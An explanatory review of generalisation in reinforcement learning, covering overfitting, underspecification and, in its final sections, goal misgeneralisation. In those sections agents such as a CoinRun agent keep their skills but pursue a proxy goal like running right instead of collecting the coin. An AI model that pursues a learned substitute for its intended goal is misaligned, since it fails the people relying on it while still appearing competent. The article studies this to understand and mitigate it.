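# How the diversity of succeeding policies bears on generalisation and risk in reinforcement learning

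## Policies, environments and what counts as success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. The agent may be a robot's controller or a program that plays a game. At each step it observes its situation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new situation and returns a number, the reward. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it tries different ones and shifts its behaviour towards actions that brought more reward.

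Training gives the agent a *policy*, a rule that specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can meet. Most tasks have more than one good policy. A delivery robot can cross a town by several streets, and if the reward depends only on the delivery, training may settle on any of them. The choice hardly matters until one of those streets closes. How well an agent copes with a new environment therefore depends partly on which solutions it learned and whether it learned more than one.

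### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state once the agent takes a given action in a given state), a reward function, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. If the robot slows down as its battery drains, for example, the battery's charge has to be part of the state.

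The agent often has only a partial view, such as a camera image in which a van hides half the street. The model is then a partially observable MDP. The policy works from observations instead of states, and it can benefit from a memory of earlier observations.

One run of the task from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* is the total reward of one episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

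G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.90 after a delay of ten steps, 0.88 after thirteen and 0.86 after fifteen. A quick solution therefore scores higher than a slow one, even when both end in the same place.

Either the environment or the policy can be random, so the same policy can earn different returns in different episodes. Saying that a policy "has return 0.90" means that its expected return, the average over episodes, is 0.90. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return. There may be many optimal policies, because when two actions are tied for best, an optimal policy can take either.

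### Families of environments

An MDP describes a single environment, but a discussion of transfer needs more than one. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a collection of related environments as one *contextual MDP*. The context is a value, such as a random seed, an identification number or a list of parameters, that determines which environment the agent is in. It stays fixed within an episode and can alter the starting states, transitions, rewards and observations, but not the available actions. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, write the state as a pair (c, s′), where c is the context and s′ is the part that can change from step to step. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) gives obstacle positions and layout geometry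 as examples of a context.

In Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI, a program generates each level of a game from a seed, so the game is the contextual MDP and the seed is the context. In the standard protocol, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels, called the *training environments*, and researchers then test it on the full range of levels, called the *test environments*. Medicine has the same structure, with each patient as a context who may react differently to the same treatment.

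A context differs from ordinary chance because it stays fixed for a whole episode, and the agent may never have met it before. If a wheel slips on one step in a hundred, by contrast, the slip belongs to the dynamics of a single environment, and the agent can practise with it throughout training. Kirk and colleagues point out that treating a simulator's random seed as a context would blur this distinction, since every environment would then be deterministic. They choose not to, because nobody controls the seed outside a simulator.

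Any change between training and test in starting states, dynamics, rewards or observations is a *distribution shift*. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates each with a small grid on which an agent has to reach a target:

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent starts on the bottom side | It starts on the right side |
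| Dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell at every step |
| Reward | −0.0001 for a move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the target | −0.1, −1 and +1 |
| Observation | The agent sees the cells around it | The same view, shifted by one cell along both axes |

The new reward on this grid keeps the target in the same place, but the penalty for each step is now a tenth of the penalty for hitting an obstacle, up from a hundred-thousandth. A cautious detour that added almost no penalty in training now adds a large one.

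### Performance in a new environment

The simplest measure of how much an agent loses on the way from training to test is the *generalisation gap*: its average performance in the training environments minus its average performance in the test environments. If R stands for expected return,

gap(π) = R_train(π) − R_test(π)

for a policy π. A small gap can mislead. A policy that acts at random does about equally badly everywhere and has a gap near zero, as Kirk and colleagues warn. And if the rewards of the two sets of environments are on different scales, as in the grid example, the size of the gap carries little information. They recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, useful for breaking a tie or where a user cares more about a predictable result than about the highest average. Among policies with exactly the same training return the two measures coincide,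 since whichever policy has the smaller gap also has the higher test return.

What counts as success also depends on what the agent may do in the test environment before it is evaluated. In *zero-shot transfer* it gets no practice there, and its first episode counts. Kirk and colleagues let the policy use the history of that episode, so a robot that finds a street closed may try another, provided that training gave it a policy that does so. They study this strict setting because current agents often learn too slowly, or too dangerously, to rely on learning during deployment. Even an agent that will keep learning after deployment has to perform reasonably well from the start.

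*Few-shot adaptation* allows the agent a small fixed number of trial episodes in the new environment. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes learning a task "within just a handful of episodes", and *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) lets the agent use K runs in the new task, with their rewards, to adapt. Most work of this kind trains the agent on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) also limits the number of trials but trains the agent in only one environment. After k episodes in the test environment, the agent has to commit to one policy, and its score is the expected return of that policy there. The returns from the trials don't count, so a crash during a trial doesn't lower the score, though it might badly damage a real robot.

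### Two tests of success

"Success in training" can mean two things, and they do not always pick out the same policies.

One way to define success is with a yes/no test of whether a policy has a property the designer specifies. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) use a simulated taxi that must carry passengers without running out of fuel, and their property is that the taxi finishes five jobs with probability 1. A designer could instead set a safety limit, such as keeping the probability of reaching an unsafe state below 0.1.

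Because passengers appear at random places, a single trial cannot show whether a taxi policy passes. A poor policy may succeed by luck, and even a thousand successful trials give only an estimate. Gross and colleagues use an exact calculation instead of sampling. Once the policy is fixed, every state has a definite action, so the MDP becomes a chain of states with known transition probabilities. A program builds this chain from every state the policy can reach from the starting state, then computes the probability of finishing the five jobs. This works only where someone can write down the full model of the environment, which rules out most physical robots.

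The other test uses the return. A policy succeeds if its return in training is within a stated margin ε of the best possible:

R_train(π) ≥ R_train(π*) − ε

where π* is an optimal policy. Kumar and colleagues impose this condition on every policy that their method learns. The best possible return is rarely known, so they first train an ordinary agent and take the highest return it achieves as a stand-in. If that agent has missed a much better solution, the bar sits lower than ε suggests.

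The yes/no test ignores speed, so it can admit a slow policy whose return falls outside the margin. The return test uses an average, so it can admit a fast policy that occasionally fails, which a requirement of probability 1 would exclude. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a map, which it can learn to do perfectly for its training zoos. Looking through windows is the better strategy in a new zoo if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, but a test that requires certain success in training would admit only the map-reading policy.

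### Three routes to a goal

To illustrate the definitions, suppose an agent has to reach a goal on the far side of a river valley, and three routes lead there in the training environment. The bridge is the quickest, with a return of 0.90. A riverside path takes slightly longer and has a return of 0.88, and a road over higher ground has a return of 0.86. Discounting alone could produce such differences, as with the delays of ten, thirteen and fifteen steps above.

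Then the agent enters a new world. With probability 0.2, a flood has blocked both the bridge and the path. With probability 0.1, a rockfall has blocked the road. With probability 0.7, nothing has changed. Flood and rockfall never occur together, and the condition stays the same for as long as the agent is in that world. This condition is the context in the contextual MDP, and the shift is in the dynamics. An agent that sets out on a blocked route does not arrive, and its return is 0.

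| Route | Return in training | New world: no change (0.7) | New world: flood (0.2) | New world: rockfall (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Riverside path | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Road | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |

All three routes reach the goal in training, so they all pass a yes/no test of arrival. Under the return test, success depends on ε. The best return is 0.90, so with ε = 0.05 a policy needs at least 0.85, and all three routes succeed. With ε = 0.03 it needs at least 0.87, so the road fails, even though it is the only route that stays open in a flood.

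### What could succeed and what the agent has learned

The *set of succeeding policies* contains every policy that passes the chosen test in the training environment or environments, whether or not any learner has found it. It depends only on those environments, the test and, for the return test, ε. A larger ε can only add policies to the set. Kumar and colleagues define nearly the same set under the name "policy robustness set", but restrict it to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The set defined here also includes, for example, a policy that chooses between the bridge and the path by coin toss.

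Strictly speaking, the three-route example has more than three succeeding policies. A policy gives an action in every state, including states that never come up on the way to the goal, so two policies that both cross the bridge may differ in what they would do on the road. Counting one policy for each route is enough for the calculations.

A *repertoire* is the finite collection of succeeding policies that an agent has learned and kept. Ordinary training usually produces a repertoire of one, however many policies would succeed. Kumar and colleagues compare this with a walk through a forest, where a standard agent may learn only the shortest path, while a person finds and remembers several, including longer ones. To give an agent similar alternatives, they train a single policy with an extra input z, which stays constant throughout each episode and takes one of a fixed list of values. Each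 value of z produces a different way of acting, so one neural network can hold the entire repertoire.

We therefore can't infer the size of the repertoire from the size of the set. With ε = 0.05, an agent that has learned only the bridge has a repertoire of one, though the path and the road would also have succeeded. If there is a flood, the road helps the agent only if it has also learned that route or has time to learn it. A second agent might have learned two policies, the bridge and the path, but the flood would stop both.

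Diversity thus raises two separate questions about any agent that has succeeded in training. The first is how many different policies would have succeeded. If there are many, and they would perform differently in other environments, this diversity is a risk, because success in training does not show how the one policy that training happened to produce will behave in a new environment. The second is how many of these policies the agent has kept. Having several is useful, provided that the agent can tell when to switch between them.

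## Overfitting to the training environment

An agent *overfits* when its policy earns a high return in the training environments by relying on something that holds there but not in other environments where the agent should do the same task. This definition excludes a policy that does badly everywhere, which has failed to learn.

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, researchers routinely hold some examples back to check for overfitting. Reinforcement learning researchers were slower to adopt this practice. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) still described it as customary to train and test an agent in the same environments.

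### Three forms of overfitting

If a delivery robot practises one journey until it arrives every time, its policy could depend on the practice conditions in at least three ways.

The robot may have memorised a sequence of actions, such as driving forty metres forward, turning left, and driving another twenty metres. If nothing random happens and the robot always starts at the same spot, this works even with the camera covered. If the start is moved back by a few metres, the robot turns too early and hits a wall.

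Or the robot may use its camera but learn to turn left at a red van that was parked at the corner throughout training. The van is an incidental feature of the observations that predicts the right action during training but has no bearing on the task, so the robot misses the turn when the van is gone.

A third robot might recognise the corner itself but take it at a speed that is safe only on a dry road. It has learned a strategy that works only under the training dynamics. Better vision would not help it in the rain, because it already sees the corner correctly and its speed was the best choice in training.

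A single policy can overfit to the starting place, the van and the road surface all at once, so a crash at the corner does not show which kind of overfitting caused it. To find out, an experimenter has to change one of the three at a time.

Adding randomness to training is a common defence against memorised sequences, since the same actions can then lead to different places, but it does not always work. Cobbe and colleagues cite maze experiments from 2018 by Chiyuan Zhang, Vinyals and others, whose agents could memorise particular mazes. Random starting points and "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, often failed to prevent overfitting. A likely reason is that an agent can memorise the right move for every position in a familiar maze, and those moves still work after a random start or a repeated action.

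Reliance on incidental features can be just as severe. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* collects published results on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. One learning method, VRL3, succeeded in about 90% of attempts in the original scene and in none after a change of colours that the benchmark labels easy. Another, PIE-G, fell only from about 86% to 65%. But a large change of camera position brought PIE-G down to 16%, below VRL3's 22%, so its tolerance of new colours said little about its tolerance of new viewpoints. (The training figures are approximate, because they come from published curves.)

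### New samples and changed conditions

A policy can do worse after training even when nothing about the task has changed, because the agent practised in a limited number of environments. It can also do worse because conditions have moved outside anything in training. Let R_new be the policy's expected return in fresh environments from the same family as the training ones, and R_shift its expected return after a distribution shift. The total loss is then

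R_train − R_shift = (R_train − R_new) + (R_new − R_shift)

*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) distinguishes *within-task* generalisation, tested on new random seeds of the same simulator, from *out-of-task* generalisation, tested on a different setting of the simulator. Training on more environments of the same kind should shrink R_train − R_new, because a larger sample better represents the family of environments. It need not shrink R_new − R_shift, because the extra environments still come from the original conditions.

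Their results on Thrower, a task in which a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed, show the difference. Agents trained on between 1 and 100 seeds and were then tested on 100 new ones in three settings: under the usual conditions, with the starting state multiplied by 100, and with random noise of variance 0.2 added to the observations. Returns are negative, so a figure closer to zero is better.

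| Training seeds | Usual conditions | Starting state × 100 | Noisy observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.09 | −110.31 | −114.8 |
| 5 | −52.77 | −64.51 | −106.3 |
| 100 | −49.68 | −58.85 | −93.7 |

Training on more seeds roughly halved the shortfall under the usual conditions. With the stretched starting state, the one-seed and hundred-seed agents both lost about 9 points. With noise, the one-seed agent lost 16 points, the five-seed agent 54 and the hundred-seed agent 44, measured against separate baseline runs that lie within two points of the table's first column. The five-seed agent thus lost most of its advantage over the one-seed agent. The agents trained on more seeds still scored higher in every column, but their lead under the usual conditions was a poor predictor of their lead under noise.

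How much a shift harms performance also depends on what changes. *A Unified Taxonomy* now lists *policy implementation* as a source of shift, alongside starting states, dynamics, rewards and observations. With a change in policy implementation, the environment stays the same, but the learned network selects different actions because it runs at lower numerical precision or on different hardware. The taxonomy classes a static change of colours as a new starting state, because the scene is already set when the episode begins, but a moved camera as a change in observations.

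The grid test that accompanies this taxonomy applies one change at a time, at episode 250 of 400, and lets the agent go on learning afterwards. It therefore measures recovery as well as immediate damage, which makes it a test of adaptation and not of how a frozen policy transfers. For DQN, a method that learns to estimate the value of each action, the average success rate over the full run was:

| Change at episode 250 | Success rate over 400 episodes |
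|---|---|
| None | 0.687 |
| Policy implementation | 0.639 |
| Dynamics | 0.616 |
| Reward | 0.594 |
| Starting state | 0.522 |
| Observation | 0.479 |

These differences arise entirely in the last 150 episodes, so they understate the effect. Over those episodes alone, the shifted view lowered DQN's success rate by about 0.55 on average, and the moving obstacles by about 0.19. PPO, a method that adjusts the policy itself in small steps, declined most with the moving obstacles and only slightly with the shifted view.

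A frozen policy can also lose much more return under one disturbance than another. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a PPO policy trained without noise had a return of 5,751. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut this to 901 when added to the observations and to 3,790 when added to the actions. A claim of "robustness to distribution shift" is therefore uninformative unless it specifies the shift. The comparison does not prove that observation noise is worse in general, because equal standard deviations need not be equally strong disturbances.

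### How researchers demonstrated the problem

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues first tested how well agents generalised across the random seeds of ordinary simulators. Agents needed about ten training seeds to generalise well on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and about five on Thrower. These numbers are small because the simulators contain little variety. In a task with five randomly placed boxes and a signal showing which one counted, a gap between training and test performance remained even with 100 seeds. A gap also remained after training on 10,000 images in tasks where the agent uncovered a photograph or handwritten digit piece by piece and identified what it showed. Agents that also learned to predict the next state did no better. Their gap was wider on Thrower, and one appeared on a reaching task where ordinary agents had shown none.

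They also devised a test for memorisation in Cartpole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. They divided the pole's possible angles into three ranges and, with probability p, multiplied each range's reward by a random number between −1 and 1 that stayed constant for each seed. Training therefore contained a pattern that held nowhere else. With one seed, the agent learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds, there were too many random patterns to memorise, and the agent followed the true reward until p reached 1, when no true reward remained and performance collapsed. Thrower showed the same contrast. Variety seems to help partly by making memorisation harder than solving the task.

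*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) varied the dynamics, whereas those earlier experiments mostly varied seeds. It used three versions of each of six simulated control tasks. The first kept the physical parameters at their default values, the second drew each parameter from an interval around the default, and the third drew each from above or below that interval. An agent trained on the second version can then be tested on similar parameters (interpolation) or more extreme ones (extrapolation).

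As expected, extrapolation was harder than interpolation, for which ordinary training on varied environments was fairly successful. Surprisingly, two standard algorithms generalised better than two methods designed for generalisation. The specialised methods were EPOpt, which trains on the environments where the policy currently does worst, and RL², which gives the policy a memory so that it can adapt as it acts. The evidence against them is weaker than it seems, because RL² was difficult to train and had the same resources as the simpler algorithms, and EPOpt did improve generalisation for one algorithm and one network design on tasks with continuous actions.

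Cobbe and colleagues measured how the gap changes as the number of training environments grows into the thousands. They built a video game for the purpose, CoinRun, whose levels come from seeds, as Procgen's do. The character starts at the far left, has to pass obstacles that kill on contact, and earns the only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. (Since the coin never lies anywhere else, the test levels cannot expose an agent that has learned to run right and ignore the coin.)

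The researchers trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so only the variety of levels differed. The test levels came from the same generator, but the agents had not trained on them. The scores below, for a three-layer network and a deeper one, are averages over five repetitions.

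| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 97.82 | 90.92 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| No limit | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

Trained on 100 levels, both networks score about 33 points lower on new ones. The gap falls below 2 points at 4,000 training levels for the deeper network and at 16,000 for the small one. The deeper network also scores higher on new levels with every training set larger than 100 levels, although its size might have been expected to make it memorise more and generalise less.

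The number of levels needed to close the gap varies by game. In one set of random mazes, where the agent sees only the cells around it and has to remember where it has been, the gap was still almost 12 points at 16,000 levels and closed at around 128,000. More levels help because they narrow the set of succeeding policies, as the next section discusses.

Cobbe and colleagues tried standard remedies from supervised learning on a fixed set of 500 levels. A penalty on large network weights (L2 regularisation) reduced the gap, and dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, reduced it less. Rescaling the network's internal signals (batch normalisation) and covering parts of the image with randomly coloured rectangles both raised test scores. Making the agent's behaviour more random gave the largest gains, whether by overriding some of its actions with random ones or by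 rewarding the policy for being less predictable. Combining three of the remedies gave only a slight further gain, so the researchers inferred that they may address similar causes. The success of random actions seems to conflict with the maze experiments, where sticky actions often failed, but Cobbe and colleagues expected the effect to vary substantially between environments.

In 2020, Procgen, the suite of generated games, extended this design from one kind of game to many. With 200 training levels, the standard number in Procgen, CoinRun agents were still far from closing the gap, so one method has plenty of room to outperform another. Under the standard protocol, the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so the test measures R_train − R_new without distribution shift. Some authors nevertheless describe Procgen as a test of out-of-distribution generalisation.

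### More tasks, and the right kind of variety

Recent work has studied what sort of variety helps and how performance declines as conditions move away from those in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) used MolmoSpaces, a collection of simulated household scenes in which a robot arm must pick up objects. They started with a general-purpose robot policy that succeeded in about 30% of attempts and trained it further on between 1 and 144 tasks. A set of 144 tasks, for example, combined twelve objects with twelve scenes each.

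Further training on one task improved the policy on that task but made it worse at picking up unseen objects. As the number of tasks grew, this loss became a gain for methods that use a *critic*, a learned estimate of the return that follows each action. Their success rates exceeded the starting policy's by up to 58 percentage points in unseen scenes and up to 39 on unseen objects. A simpler method, which trains the policy to imitate its own successful attempts, gained much less.

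In a separate comparison, the researchers varied scenes and objects one at a time. Training on one object in sixteen scenes barely improved performance on unseen objects over the starting policy. Training on eight objects, each in one scene, improved performance on both unseen objects and unseen scenes. In their view, this is because a new scene mostly looks different, while a new object may need a different grasp. This fits the forms of overfitting described above. Varied scenes discourage reliance on incidental features but leave the agent with a single grasping strategy, which fails on a differently shaped object.

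However, the manipulation tasks in the LIBERO collection have less in common with one another, and training on as many as 64 of them did not improve performance on unseen ones. All of these experiments took place in simulation.

*Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer, 2026) introduces artificial control problems with a scale for how far test conditions lie from training, which LIBERO lacks. Every number describing the state stays between 0 and 1 during training, so researchers can test an agent in bands of states outside that range. They can also compare its actions with the best ones, which are known because the designers generate the optimal policy along with the environment. Across three algorithms and many task settings, performance fell by an average of 1.38% in the nearest band and 5.10% in the farthest, with standard deviations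 of 1.90 and 4.70.

The scoring scale makes these losses look milder than they are beside those on Adroit or HalfCheetah. A policy that always takes the same middling action already scores about 0.75 out of 1 in the training range, so a 5% fall from near the top is roughly a fifth of the gap between that policy and a perfect one. The test also scores each action separately, so it doesn't capture how a small error can lead to a worse state. Pleiss and colleagues present the runs as a demonstration of their tool, not as new findings.

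The agents that did best within the training range also tended to lose the most performance in the farthest band, with a correlation of 0.66. Thrower showed a similar pattern under noise. This may be partly trivial, since an agent that learned little has little performance to lose. The better agent can also stay ahead despite a larger loss.

### Why a high training score cannot reveal overfitting

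R_train depends only on what a policy does in situations that come up during training. The robot that turns at the red van and the robot that turns at the corner take the same actions and earn the same return as long as the van stays there, so longer training or more careful scoring on the same street will never distinguish them.

Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme case of overfitting by giving random labels to the 10,000 images of handwritten digits that their agent had to uncover and name. After they enlarged the network, the agent could achieve a perfect training score, even though nothing it learned from random labels could help with a new image.

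Training scores can even rank agents in the wrong order. Among the small-network agents in CoinRun, the one trained on 100 levels had the highest training score, 99.45, and the lowest score on new test levels, 66.79.

The one exception is when every training episode takes place in a new environment. The agent then cannot practise a level before its score counts, so Cobbe and colleagues accept the training score as a reasonable proxy for generalisation. Even then, the score covers only new samples from the same family of environments. If the red van appeared in every generated street, generating more streets would not reveal that the robot was using it.

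### An agent for one fixed environment

Someone who builds a controller for one machine on one production line might argue that overfitting doesn't matter, because the controller will never be used anywhere else, and that memorising the right movements is an advantage.

If a policy will be used in exactly the conditions it was trained in, training return is the right measure and overfitting does no harm. Training for generality can also lower performance. The small CoinRun network scored 99.45 on the 100 levels it trained on, but only 90.87 in training when the levels never repeated. On MolmoSpaces, policies that specialised in one task did slightly better on it than multi-task policies did on average across theirs. More varied training does not always lower scores, though. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins to collect, agents with unlimited levels scored 15.96 in training,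 against 14.04 for agents with only 100.

An agent can overfit even when the environment is fixed, which weakens the objection. In Thrower, a single simulator with one set of physical laws, an agent trained on one seed did about half as well on new seeds as an agent trained on a hundred. When positions and speeds vary continuously, no amount of training covers every starting state, so the task itself requires some generalisation. A builder can easily check for overfitting by holding back some starting states for a test.

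A second difficulty is that the agent often trains in a simulator but works on a real machine, with friction, wear and sensor noise that the simulator leaves out. Even if the environment is identical, the trained network may have to run on a cheaper chip. In the grid test, rounding the numbers from which the policy selects its actions lowered the success rates of all three learning methods, even though the grid itself was unchanged.

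## When many policies succeed equally well in training

The robot that turns at the red van and the robot that turns at the corner pass the same test. This is an example of *underspecification*, where several policies succeed in training but behave differently elsewhere, so success in training does not determine which one the agent learns. The term comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

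Overfitting is a fault in a particular policy, whereas underspecification is a feature of the task and its success test, and is present even when training happens to produce a policy that generalises well. The robot that watches the corner still works when the van drives off, but a second training run with a different random seed might have produced the other robot.

### Eighty-two identical taxis

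Policies can be underspecified even when they behave identically throughout training. Gross and colleagues studied a taxi that has to finish five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy for this task with a model checker, the program they also used to test success exactly. They then trained 100 neural networks to copy the optimal policy's action in every state, a method known as behavioural cloning. The networks differed only in their random seeds.

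The researchers built the chain of states that each network's policy could reach and compared the chains. Eighty-two of the 100 chains were the same. These policies visited the same states, took the same actions there and finished five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 failed the test, and some never finished five jobs.

Gross and colleagues ranked the inputs to each of the 82 networks by how strongly a small change in each input would affect the network's output. Some networks were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's east–west position, and others the reverse. The researchers took five policies that differed in this way and raised the number of jobs. The table gives each policy's probability of finishing all the jobs.

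| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the five | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Majority vote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
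| Best policy within the permissive combination | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With seven jobs, policy 2 always succeeds and policies 1 and 3 never do. No test on five jobs could have predicted this, because the five policies behaved identically there. A likely cause is that the state includes a count of finished jobs, so a sixth job gives the networks inputs that were absent from training, and each extrapolates differently. Gross and colleagues leave to future work whether the rankings of inputs could have predicted which policy would last longest.

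Five policies on one small task are weak evidence of how large such differences usually are. But reinforcement learning leaves a network more freedom than cloning does, because cloning data specify the right action in every training state, while a reward for reaching a destination leaves even the route open.

The last two rows of the table combine the five policies. Under majority vote, the taxi takes whichever action most of them would choose. This works perfectly up to seven jobs. At eight jobs it scores 0, which is worse than either picking one of the five at random (0.046) or using policy 2 alone (0.23).

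The *permissive* combination allows any action that at least one of the five would choose, so it often leaves several actions open. The model checker searched the allowed actions in the shifted task and found a way of choosing among them that finishes all ten jobs. The score of 100% means only that such a way exists. A taxi that chose among the allowed actions without a model of the new task might still run out of fuel. The practical gain is a smaller search, over 6,209 states instead of the full task's 72,064.

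### The coin that moved

An agent can fail at its intended task while remaining competent, and CoinRun is the best-known example. The game always puts the coin at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward on every level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

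They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In the new environment the agent keeps its skills but earns little reward, because it acts as if it had a different goal. The reward was specified correctly, since it was given only for the coin. The formal definition requires the agent's path to be more probable under a policy that aims at some goal than under one that follows a fixed rule with no goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition does not specify how little reward counts as low.

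Judged by its success rate alone, the agent would have looked like a partly successful coin-seeker. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin on 59.13% of them, but a policy that only moves and jumps to the right at random collected it on 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.63 points to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also observed the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

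The wrong goals "run to the right" and "go to the end wall" both fit the training levels. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic's estimates of future return, however, were highest just before the wall. So the policy and its critic had learned different substitutes for the coin during training.

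*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution used in training. The reward then can't favour either goal, so which one is learned depends on the learner's inductive biases.

These inclinations are hard to predict. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. When they tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, shape usually mattered more than colour.

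The preferences were consistent across pairs of objects, though nothing in training required them to be. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a single score per object using three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Brown and Young also found that a preference learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that were no longer part of the goal. Two agents that succeed at the same final training task can therefore have different preferences in other situations because of what they learned earlier.

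### Do more training environments narrow the choice?

The natural remedy is to train in more environments. Let Sᵢ be the set of policies that succeed in environment i. The policies that succeed in every one of n environments form the intersection

S(n) = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

and an extra environment can only remove policies from it, never add any. In the river valley, suppose the agent trains in the unchanged world, the flooded one and the one with the rockfall. The flood eliminates the policies that always take the bridge or always take the path, and the rockfall eliminates the policy that always takes the road. No fixed route is left. What survives are policies that respond to what they observe, for instance by taking the bridge unless it is under water and the road if it is.

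This argument holds only if a policy must succeed in each environment separately. Ordinary training maximises average return, and under that criterion adding environments can enlarge the set of succeeding policies. With ε = 0.05, for example, a policy that falls 0.06 short of the best return in a single environment fails. If we add a second environment where the policy achieves the best return, its average shortfall drops to 0.03 and it passes.

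*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can succeed in training while pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal can be distinguished from a substitute on only a share α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the substitute loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If a policy counts as succeeding when its average loss is at most ε, and α ≤ ε, then a policy that pursues the substitute everywhere succeeds.

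The theorem shows that such a policy exists but not that training will find it, so they also ran experiments with a simulated mouse. In two tasks it had to find cheese, which was nearly always in the corner of a maze in one and nearly always on a dish in the other. In a third, it had to collect keys to open chests, and there were nearly always more chests than keys. Ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of the levels were exceptions. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found a great improvement when the coin's position was random on 2% of levels.

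One way to restore the stricter requirement is to judge a policy by its worst level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure *regret*, the gap between a policy's return on a level and the best return possible there. They prove that a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum cannot misgeneralise on any mixture of those levels. Training methods that prioritise high-regret levels did better than ordinary training in most of their tests, but in the key task one of these methods did worse because it estimated the best possible return badly.

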